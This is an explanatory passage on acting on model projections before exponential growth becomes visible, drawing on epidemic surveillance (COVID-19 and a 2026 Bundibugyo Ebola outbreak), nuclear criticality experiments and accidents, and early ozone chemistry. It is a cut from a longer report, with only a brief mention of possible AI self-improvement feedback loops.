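# Precedents for Acting on Model Projections Before Growth Becomes Visible

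## How growth can go unnoticed after a threshold is crossed

In a feedback loop, the output of one round becomes the input of the next. People with an infectious disease infect others, who infect others in turn. A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The process grows if each round produces more than the last and dies out if each produces less, and the point between the two is called the threshold. People rarely notice when a process crosses it, because the numbers are still small and change slowly at first, and decision-makers' data may be weeks or years old. Anyone who wants to act before the growth is visible has to rely on a model, a set of explicit assumptions from which one can calculate how the process will develop. Nuclear engineers, treaty negotiators and health ministers have all been in this position, and some researchers think that developers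 of artificial intelligence (AI) may be in it soon.

### A factor just below one and a factor just above it

In the simplest model of a feedback loop, the size of each round is the size of the previous round multiplied by a fixed factor. The threshold is a factor of exactly 1, where each round is the same size as the last. The process is called subcritical below that threshold and supercritical above it. In an epidemic, the factor is the reproduction number R, the average number of people infected by one infected person. In a chain reaction, it is the neutron multiplication factor k.

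Two processes that start at the same size, one with a factor of 0.95 and one with a factor of 1.05, develop like this:

| Rounds completed | Size at factor 0.95 (start = 1) | Size at factor 1.05 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 131 |

The counts do not jump when the factor passes 1. If they scatter by a fifth from round to round, nobody could say with confidence after three rounds which process is growing and which is shrinking. After a hundred rounds, one is about 22,000 times the size of the other. The ambiguity lasts longer when the factors are closer to the threshold. With factors of 0.99 and 1.01, it takes 35 rounds before one process is even twice as large as the other.

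In real processes, the factor does not stay fixed. As an epidemic spreads, fewer people can still catch the disease and frightened people stay at home, so the result is 131 only if nothing intervenes. The factor is also an average, which is a poor guide when numbers are tiny. Even at an R of 2.5, a single infected traveller may infect nobody, and the outbreak ends. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) used a computer model of travel and infection to reconstruct the early spread of COVID-19 through Europe and the United States. To allow for this role of chance, they dated the onset of local transmission to the first day with at least ten new infections, because an outbreak that large was very unlikely to die out by chance.

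### How long a round takes

The factor gives growth per round. Growth per day also depends on the generation time, which is how long one round takes, such as the time from one infection to the next. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* makes this distinction for epidemics, stating that the reproduction number describes spread per disease generation and contains no information about how quickly cases rise over time.

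If every round takes the same time T, the factor per round R and the growth rate r are linked by R = e^(rT), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies both formulas to mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands. Combining them gives a doubling time of T × ln 2 / ln R. At a factor of 1.05, doubling takes about 14 rounds, which is 71 days if each round takes five days and 14 milliseconds if each takes one millisecond. Growth with a higher factor can be slower if its rounds take longer. A disease with an R of 2 and a generation time of ten days doubles every ten days, while one with an R of 1.2 and a generation time of one day doubles in less than four days.

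Analysts often work backwards from observed growth to the reproduction number, R. They can read the growth rate off a curve of new cases without knowing how the disease spreads, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains, but they must assume a distribution of generation times to calculate R. Sustained growth in a closed population therefore shows that R is above 1, but estimates of how far above depend on that assumption as well as the data.

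### Detection lag

Detection lag is the time between an event and its appearance in the data that decision-makers see. When a process is growing, this lag makes it look smaller than it is. Suppose that cases double every 3 days and that authorities report them 12 days late. Cases double four times during the lag, so the true number is 16 times the reported one. The error reverses when cases start to decline, and reported cases keep rising for 12 days after actual cases have begun to fall.

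The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 is a recent example. Its cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Zaire species behind most Ebola outbreaks. The first patient known so far fell ill on 24 April, and a laboratory first detected the virus 20 days later, on 14 May (Akem and Oben, 2026, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*). The first signal from the community came on 5 May, 11 days after that patient fell ill, and the official alert followed on 8 May. According to *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026), the first tests were negative because local laboratories used a widely available kit that recognises only the Zaire species. Once samples had travelled some 3,000 km to Kinshasa, sequencing identified the virus within 16 hours. The virus had possibly passed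 from animals to people two to three months earlier. If cases doubled every ten days, a single case would become 64 after two months and 512 after three.

By 20 May, Congolese laboratories had confirmed eight cases. *Report Ebola update 20-05-2026* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 400 to 900 had occurred. Officials had also listed 516 suspected cases, so they knew there was an outbreak but not how large it was. A week later, the same group made a new estimate in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), using two methods. One started from the 240 deaths that authorities had reported among suspected and confirmed patients. If 30% of those deaths were due to the virus, it had caused 72. If the disease kills 33% of patients, as in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, 72 deaths correspond to about 218 cases. But patients who died had fallen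 ill 11 days earlier on average, and the outbreak had grown since. If cases doubled every ten days, correcting for that growth roughly doubles the estimate, to 451.

The main weakness of the estimates is their inputs. A doubling time of 7 days gives 596 cases and one of 14 days gives 371, a tolerable spread. The share of deaths due to the virus matters more. If it was 100% instead of 30%, every estimate more than triples, and the highest reaches about 2,520. Under all of these assumptions, laboratories had confirmed only a fraction of the cases, but the exact fraction depends on the assumptions used.

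Besides detecting cases late, surveillance can miss them altogether. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size* quotes an official of Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, who estimated that 30 to 40% of Bundibugyo cases were being detected. If that share stays constant, reported cases are too low but still double at the right speed. If it changes, the reported growth rate is wrong too. Davis and colleagues estimated that US surveillance had caught 9 in 1,000 COVID-19 infections by 8 March 2020 and 17 in 1,000 by 14 March, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Better testing alone could have nearly doubled the reported count in those six days. Surveillance can also miss an outbreak because another illness masks it. US systems that tracked respiratory illness registered nothing unusual in early 2020 because so many patients had seasonal influenza,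 according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*.

There is only limited evidence that shorter detection delays mean smaller outbreaks. *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) compares four outbreaks of Ebola and the related Marburg virus. Delays of 19 and 25 days preceded outbreaks of 66 and 64 cases, a delay of 43 days preceded 164 cases, and the 85-day delay in West Africa in 2013–14 preceded 28,616. The paper rightly calls the comparison illustrative, since it covers so few outbreaks. The Bundibugyo outbreak fits the pattern badly, as it was detected 20 days after the first known symptoms but had more than 11,000 confirmed cases by November. Part of the explanation may be that the first known patient was not the first patient, in which case the true delay was far longer. Insecurity and the lack of a licensed vaccine will also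 have contributed.

### Above the threshold, fast, or harmful

Being above the threshold, growing fast and doing visible harm are properties of a process that can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as one.

In late 2019, the virus that causes COVID-19 was above its threshold in Wuhan but had done almost no visible harm. The simulated epidemics in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* have a median of zero hospitalisations by 1 December, so hospital admissions would have been useless as an alarm at that point.

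An outside supply can drive fast growth even when the process is not supercritical. With 100 imported cases added per round, starting from nothing, the loop with a factor of 0.95 reaches about 800 cases after ten rounds, and the loop with a factor of 1.05 reaches about 1,260. Both curves climb steeply, and an observer without a model would probably call both explosive. But the subcritical loop levels off just under 2,000, while the other reaches about 261,000 after a hundred rounds. If the imports stop, the subcritical loop dies out and the other keeps growing. To tell them apart, the observer has to measure the feedback separately from the supply.

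The Congolese figures for autumn 2026 appear to show harm without growth. The World Health Organization (WHO) bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put confirmed cases at 5,794 on 26 August. Akande and colleagues gave a total of 8,665 for 5 October, and a later WHO bulletin gave 11,613 for 17 November. New cases held roughly steady, at about 72 a day in the first interval and 69 in the second, although the cumulative total doubled in 83 days, which could be mistaken for exponential growth. Unless detection was getting worse, each case was causing roughly one more, which put the outbreak close to the threshold for growth. Officials still reported 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November.

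### Projections and forecasts

A model's output can be a forecast or a projection. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen, and a projection as a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, usually without saying how likely those assumptions are. Climate scientists make much the same distinction. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, classes scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts, and the World Bank adds that a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". A British modeller in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, uses "projection" only for an extrapolation under unchanged conditions and "scenario" where conditions change, while the definition of a projection from Runge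 and colleagues covers both. They add that scenarios can be combined into a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, if together they span the important uncertainties.

The distinction between forecasts and projections matters most when someone checks the model afterwards. A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because its conditions never came about, and *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* accounts for this in its scoring. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* gives three projections for the Bundibugyo outbreak, which start from 2,073 cases in July and reach about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027. The actual count had passed all three totals two months before that date. They would have failed as forecasts, but as projections they should be judged on their assumptions. The two lower ones assumed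 that the outbreak would level off, and the highest assumed that it would keep adding cases at its recent pace, an average of about 48 a day, when the actual number in autumn was about 70. They still fell short as planning tools, because none covered what happened.

The US public health agency's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) is harder to judge. In the scenario that assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and isolation of 70% of patients, only about one simulation in 20 passed 10,000 cases within three months. The confirmed count after three months was below 6,000, but if laboratories found only 30 to 40% of cases, the true number was above 14,000. Either a rare outcome occurred or, more plausibly, one of the assumptions was wrong.

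### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who has only a projection risks acting on growth that never happens or responding too late. The effect of a delay depends on the doubling time. Cases that double every 3 days increase fivefold during a week's delay, while cases that double every 71 days increase by 7%.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls the British response of early 2020 "too little, too late" and cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. It also criticises ministers for not examining closely enough how a lockdown would affect schoolchildren, vulnerable people and the economy. If the growth never came, a lockdown would cause those harms without any benefit.

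Mistaken action is harder to document than mistaken delay. When a government acts early and no growth follows, case counts can't show whether the action prevented growth or there was nothing to prevent. Even the figure of 23,000 is a model's estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. How to weigh the two errors depends on how much harm each would do and how likely the growth is.

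### Three precedents and an open question

In nuclear criticality safety, people who handle uranium or plutonium keep k below 1 by a deliberate margin because a runaway chain reaction can be over before anyone reacts. Ozone and climate policy relies on atmospheric models that project decades into the future. The damage mostly accumulates instead of multiplying, but it becomes visible long after the emissions that cause it, so governments must still choose between acting on projections and waiting for visible effects. In the first months of COVID-19, they had to decide within days, using patchy case counts, whether to act on modelled growth or wait for hospitals to fill.

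It is an open question whether AI systems that contribute to AI research could cause progress to speed itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold for this feedback loop, which a system can cross before any acceleration is visible.

The kind of evidence that made each model worth acting on is a better test of these cases than how they turned out, because a bad model can be right by accident and a sound projection can be wrong when conditions change.

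## Experiments and accident reports behind nuclear criticality margins

Nuclear engineers can measure how far a system is from criticality before it gets there. Few other people who act on projections can do this, and it is the main reason to trust the limits on handling uranium and plutonium. Those limits also draw on a record of accidents. Most of the accidents were caused by what people did with the material, even though the physics was well understood.

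### Measuring the distance from below

Uranium always contains a few stray neutrons because some of its nuclei split spontaneously. Each stray neutron can start a chain of fissions, leading on average to k neutrons in the next round and k² in the one after. When k is below 1, every chain dies out, but the chains last longer and produce more neutrons as k approaches 1. The average total per stray neutron, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k). Physicists call this subcritical multiplication. Imported cases in an epidemic follow the same arithmetic, which is why the loop with a factor of 0.95 and 100 imports per round levels off at 20 times 100, or 2,000.

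| k | Neutrons per source neutron, 1/(1 − k) | Inverse, 1 − k | Rounds to reach 90% of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 230 |

The multiplication climbs towards infinity as k approaches 1, and such a curve is hard to extend by eye. Its inverse falls to zero, which is easier to project. An experimenter who adds fuel in steps can plot the inverse of the neutron count after each step and extend a line through the points to zero, locating the critical point before reaching it. The detector can miss most of the neutrons, since only the ratio between successive counts matters.

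As the last column of the table shows, the count takes many rounds to settle close to the threshold, so someone who reads the counter too early will think the system is further from critical than it is. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian history, describes an accident in November 1951 at Hanford, a US plutonium site. Operators were withdrawing a neutron-absorbing rod in steps from a vessel of plutonium solution. They left too little time between steps, and the solution went supercritical. The accident injured nobody, but it contaminated the experimental area, and the site abandoned the building after a fire during the clean-up.

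### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues used inverse counts to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, which writers on AI have since used as a metaphor. In the autumn of 1942, they stacked graphite blocks embedded with lumps of uranium metal and uranium oxide under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Graphite slows neutrons down, so they are more likely to split uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rose with every layer.

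Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) reports that each night the team left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity count, which gives a figure that falls to zero at the critical point. The inverse of the count alone also falls to zero there, but it would have been misleading because the count rises with the size of the pile even if the material could never go critical at any finite size. The first three columns below are Fermi's. The fourth shows where a straight line through each row and the one above it would reach zero.

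| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius² ÷ count | Critical layer predicted by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile became critical at about the 56th layer. Lines projected from the early measurements miss by as much as seven layers, but all of them put the critical point too early, so a team relying on them would have become careful sooner than necessary. This was partly luck, because with a different shape or a badly placed detector the curve can bend the other way and put the critical point too late. Experimenters therefore take smaller steps as they get closer.

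Well before the critical layer, the team slid strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile, and took them out once a day to make the measurement. Any single strip could hold the pile below the threshold. They stopped building at layer 57. On 2 December they removed all the strips but one, then gradually drew out the last. Before the final pull, according to the Nuclear Museum, Fermi told the physicist Arthur Compton, "Now it will become self-sustaining." With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The pile reached about half a watt before the automatic safety rods went in and stopped the reaction.

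According to the Nuclear Museum, the project chose a site in the middle of a city after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. One physicist, Norman Hilberry, stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency rod. Argonne National Laboratory quotes him as later saying that he felt silly, because everyone knew the work would be all right. Weeks of foil measurements had given them reason for that confidence.

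Calculation alone would not have given the team those grounds. They had estimated multiplication factors from smaller test piles, but the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates, according to the U.S. government's official wartime history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Fermi concluded that the estimated factors had been about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error was at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold, and it was dangerous because the pile would become critical earlier than predicted. If the team had built to the planned height without counting neutrons on the way, they would have crossed the threshold without knowing it.

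### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

Almost all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they appear at once. In uranium-235, about 0.65% come later, from fragments of the split nucleus that decay after anything from a fraction of a second to a minute or so. Just above the threshold, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so the delay slows its growth. In a graphite pile, each generation of prompt neutrons takes about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006 would double the power in just over a second. With the delayed neutrons, doubling took about a minute, and Fermi's team could hold the power steady by hand, occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two.

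There is a second threshold at a k of about 1.0065. From there on, the prompt neutrons sustain the chain by themselves and the delayed ones no longer hold it back. This is prompt criticality. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a dollar and divide it into 100 cents. McLaughlin and colleagues reconstructed how fast power rose within that gap during a 1997 accident at a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, where uranium sludge had collected in a pair of tanks:

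| Excess above critical | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 147 seconds |
| 9 cents | 77 seconds |
| 67 cents | 1.5 seconds |

Nine cents is an excess of roughly 0.0006, the same as in Fermi's pile, and the doubling times agree well for two such different systems.

Above one dollar of reactivity, the growth rate depends on how long one prompt round takes. In a block of uranium metal, a round can take a hundred-millionth of a second, so an assembly 10 cents past prompt critical doubles its power about every 11 microseconds. That is too fast for an operator or a falling control rod to stop. The burst ends when k drops below 1 again, either because the metal heats up and expands or, in a solution, because bubbles form.

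In February 1956, experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had a layer of uranium solution 13 centimetres deep in a tank 76 centimetres wide. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that the difference between critical and prompt critical, or one dollar of reactivity, was one millimetre of depth in that tank. When power began to rise too quickly, a cadmium sheet dropped into the tank to shut the reaction down. The falling sheet probably caused the burst that followed by setting off waves, which briefly heaped up the liquid and carried it about two dollars past prompt critical. Distance and shielding kept the largest dose to 0.6 rem, far too little to cause illness.

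### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 criticality accidents up to 1999, 38 in research reactors and critical experiments and 22 in plants that process nuclear material. Researchers approach criticality on purpose, usually know the physics well and mostly work behind shielding or at a distance. Workers in processing plants don't intend to come near criticality and may be standing at arm's length from the vessel.

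The two best-known accidents are in the research group, although neither victim had any shielding. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was alone at Los Alamos, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the core, raising k. He saw from the neutron counters that the last brick would take the assembly past critical, but as he pulled it away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He received an estimated 510 rem and died 28 days later. Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was demonstrating an assembly with the same core to several people, lowering a beryllium shell over it with one edge propped on a screwdriver. The shell closed, and he died nine days later. Daghlian had an accurate measurement in time, but he was working so close to the known threshold that dropping one brick took the assembly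 past it.

The 22 process accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. Twenty-one of them involved solutions or slurries. Solutions are difficult to handle safely because k depends on the shape of the container as well as the amount of material. Far more neutrons escape from a long, narrow column than from a wide tank, so the same liquid can be harmless in the column and supercritical in the tank. Plants therefore prefer narrow vessels, which engineers call favourable geometry.

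An accident at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, on 15 March 1953 shows how a wrong record can hide the loss of a safety margin. Two operators transferred 26 litres of solution containing 624 grams of plutonium into a vessel that was empty according to the log. Investigators later worked out that the vessel would go critical at about 825 grams in 30 litres. The transfer would have been below that mass if the vessel had been empty, but someone had already put in 5 litres without recording it, and the vessel ended up holding 31 litres and about 840 grams. One operator later lost both legs. Even if the log had been correct, the planned transfer would have broken the plant's limit of 500 grams per vessel.

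In other cases material built up slowly and unnoticed. At Windscale in England, a trap in the pipework, installed to stop contamination from flowing backwards, held a layer of organic solvent that extracted a little plutonium from every batch that passed through. The solvent may have been there for two years before it went critical in 1970, when it contained about 2 kilograms of plutonium. McLaughlin and colleagues take the case as evidence that calculating the probability of an accident in a specific process is impracticable.

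At a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho in 1978, a valve leaked water for about a month into a tank of aluminium nitrate solution. The solution was supposed to wash out other substances and leave the uranium where it was. Once diluted, it carried uranium back into the process, and the amount in one column rose from less than 1 kilogram to about 10. The tank's density alarm was broken, and another alarm shown on the plant's drawings did not exist. A chart recorder had run out of paper weeks earlier, and staff were skipping the samples that would have revealed the problem. The plant's safety analysts had foreseen the danger of dilution in 1974, but they wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow of solution to stop. The fault lay in leaving out the situation that occurred, not in the calculation of k.

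McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind every process accident, and they blame none on equipment failure alone and none on a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. People in the plants poured, piped or recorded material in ways that the calculations had not covered. Calculation errors do happen in research, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists "computation error" as the cause of a 1952 burst at Los Alamos.

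### Tokaimura

The worst recent example happened on 30 September 1999 in Tokaimura, Japan, at a small plant owned by the fuel company JCO. Three workers were preparing 16.8 kilograms of uranium as a nitrate solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8% uranium-235, several times the level in ordinary power-station fuel. The plant's limit at that enrichment was 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch, so the job required seven batches.

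The government had licensed a process in which workers dissolved each batch in a dedicated vessel and stored the solution in tall, narrow columns. The company's own procedure replaced the dissolving vessel with 10-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers then made a more dangerous change by replacing the columns with a nearby precipitation tank that was 45 centimetres wide and held about 100 litres. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty. The tap under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers.

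The workers poured in four batches on 29 September, using a flask and a funnel. The next morning they added two more and began pouring the seventh. At around 10:35, when the flask was almost empty, the gamma alarms went off. The tank held about 45 litres of solution containing about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the batch limit. In the narrow columns, the same 45 litres would have been far below critical.

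The first burst probably went past prompt critical. Heat and bubbles then brought k back down, but the reaction did not stop. Power settled and fell only by about half over the next 17 hours, as k stayed close to 1. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank helped keep the reaction going by reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Teams of three, working under strict dose limits, took turns outside the building to open the pipes and drain the jacket. Some of the water stayed in, so they forced it out with argon gas. The reaction ended after about 20 hours, and the crews added boric acid, a neutron absorber, to keep it from restarting.

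A dose of about 4 gray-equivalents kills half of the people who receive it without treatment. The worker who held the funnel received an estimated 16 to 20 and died after 82 days. The worker who poured the solution received 6 to 10 and died after 210 days. A third worker, at a desk a few metres away, survived. About 200 residents who lived within 350 metres of the plant left their homes, and local authorities advised everyone within 10 kilometres to stay indoors. None of the evacuated residents received more than 25 millisieverts, about a quarter of the limit the authorities set for each member of the draining crews.

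JCO's licence agreement stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. The plant had no proper criticality alarm, and it had to borrow experts and neutron detectors from nearby institutes after the accident. McLaughlin and colleagues also point to pressure to work more efficiently and weak understanding of criticality at all levels of the company. Nobody there seems to have asked what k would be in the precipitation tank, although a standard calculation could have answered it.

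### How engineers set a limit today

Today an analyst uses a computer code that follows simulated neutrons through a planned arrangement of material and calculates k. Before relying on the code, the analyst runs it on benchmark experiments, which are carefully documented assemblies that really were critical. A perfect code would return a k of 1 for each. The average difference is the code's bias, and the scatter between experiments helps to determine the uncertainty of the bias. The analyst subtracts both from 1, and then subtracts an administrative margin, often 0.05, to cover errors that nobody has thought of. With invented but realistic numbers, the sum looks like this:

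| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| k of the benchmark experiments | 1.000 |
| Bias (the code returns 0.994 on average) | −0.006 |
| Uncertainty of the bias | −0.009 |
| Administrative margin | −0.050 |
| Highest permitted k | 0.935 |

The calculated k of the planned process, plus its statistical uncertainty, must stay below 0.935 in normal operation and in every abnormal condition the analyst considers credible. If the code returns values above 1 for the benchmarks, analysts usually don't use the difference to raise the limit. *Criticality safety*, a chapter of an online textbook from the University of Idaho, lists the main US guidance, including NUREG/CR-6698 on validating such codes and Regulatory Guide 3.71 on the standards for fuel plants.

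The bias and its uncertainty come from measurements, but the 0.05 margin is a convention. It is more than ten times the error in Fermi's estimates, but how much protection it gives depends on the system. In the shallow tank at Oak Ridge, where each millimetre of liquid added a dollar of reactivity, 0.05 in k would correspond to about 8 millimetres. A margin in k therefore has to be converted to litres, grams or centimetres before anyone can judge whether a worker might use it up by accident.

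That is one reason the basic US standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, also contains the double contingency principle, which says that a process should be designed so that an accident requires at least two unlikely and independent changes in conditions at the same time. By this test, Mayak's limit of 500 grams per vessel was too high even if everyone had usually obeyed it. Filling a vessel to the limit twice by mistake would have put 1,000 grams into it, well over the roughly 825 grams at which it went critical.

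The terms "independent" and "at the same time" make the principle difficult to apply. More than two things went wrong in Idaho, but they did not have to coincide by chance, because a fault that nobody notices can persist until another occurs. The alarm was already broken and the recorder already empty while the leak went on. At Tokaimura, the batch limit and the narrow columns were nominally separate protections, but the workers bypassed both when they chose to collect all seven batches in one tank.

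The record has nevertheless improved. Between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s, process plants in the Soviet Union and the United States had about one accident a year in each country. The rate then fell to about one in ten years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It credits the society's own standards, along with better equipment, oversight and the sharing of lessons. The list doesn't show how much each contributed, but the change of equipment is a strong candidate, because a narrow vessel protects workers even if they don't know the procedure. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, nearly all Soviet process vessels had an unfavourable geometry before the first accident there, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. Companies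 also have a strong financial reason to be careful. The American Nuclear Society notes that accidents from the mid-1970s on have tended to close plants for a very long time or permanently.

### Two calculations without a full test

Experimenters can approach a reactor's threshold step by step, but this is impossible for some thresholds because the first real test is the event everyone wants to avoid. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and make more nuclei fuse.

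Early calculations by Emil Konopinski, Hans Bethe and Teller suggested that this would not happen, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the ratio of gain to loss has a threshold at 1, as k does.

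Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The values "were only estimated", as Wiescher stresses in lecture slides on the subject. The three physicists dealt with this by making every doubtful assumption as pessimistic as they could. They supposed that all collisions with enough energy to overcome the electrical repulsion between the nuclei led to fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the reactions they thought likely. They set aside a still more energetic one, because it is rare and gives off its energy as gamma rays, which would not help to keep the reaction going. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* goes through these choices in plain language. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The weak point was that the "safety factor", the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of only about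 1.6, according to the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

A factor of 1.6 is a small margin for such an important calculation, but it applied only at around 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to that temperature, a bomb would have had to fission some 1,500 tonnes of material completely and put all of the energy into the air. By comparison, the core that killed Daghlian weighed 6.2 kilograms. The three physicists also left out another energy loss that would have made ignition even harder. Hans Bethe, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, argued separately that the air around a bomb would be much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, where fusion proceeds slowly. The conclusion was therefore well supported, but the 1946 report ended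 by calling for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental foundation.

By contrast, the designers of Castle Bravo, the largest nuclear test the United States ever carried out, underestimated its yield. They had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the hydrogen bomb, which used a new kind of fuel, yielded 15 when it exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses, and three atolls had to be evacuated, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013).

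The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and in this account they counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a version of this explanation, as do well-known histories of the bomb. It is plausible because lithium-7 does produce tritium when fast neutrons hit it, and physicists knew very little about that reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test implied a rate about a sixth of the one Los Alamos arrived at four months later.

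But the explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, got similar results with Livermore's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be known. Bomb designs are secret, so outsiders cannot check the new calculations in detail, but agreement between two laboratories with separate codes is better evidence than a story repeated for decades.

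The atmosphere study had to show only that a ratio stayed on one side of 1, so it could use worst-case values for whatever was unknown. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, and an error in any input could push the result either way. If the lithium story were true, the remedy would be to measure the missing reaction, as physicists did within months. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, filling that gap beforehand would not have protected the designers. They would have needed a margin for errors they could not identify, which is the purpose of the 0.05 in criticality limits.

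That margin applies only to codes that analysts have tested against experiments with similar materials, shapes and neutron energies. When a new process falls outside the benchmarks' range, the code still calculates k to as many decimal places, but the code's bias is unknown. Analysts then have to add a further margin, find better benchmarks or run a new experiment, in which they start well below critical and count neutrons as they approach it.

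## Ozone and climate projections checked against what followed

Atmospheric scientists have only one atmosphere, and the gases people release into it do much of their damage decades later, so they cannot approach a danger in small steps as Fermi's team did. But they have been publishing projections for more than fifty years, long enough to compare many of them with measurements. Governments first acted on both ozone and climate when the evidence still came mainly from models.

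### A calculation about spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they react with almost nothing. In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where these gases would end up. CFCs barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere lacks the ultraviolet wavelengths that break them apart. They therefore drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

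Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can go on destroying ozone until another reaction binds it. Each chlorine atom leaves at most one chlorine atom behind, so the reaction cannot multiply as a nuclear chain reaction can. The damage depends on how much CFC people release.

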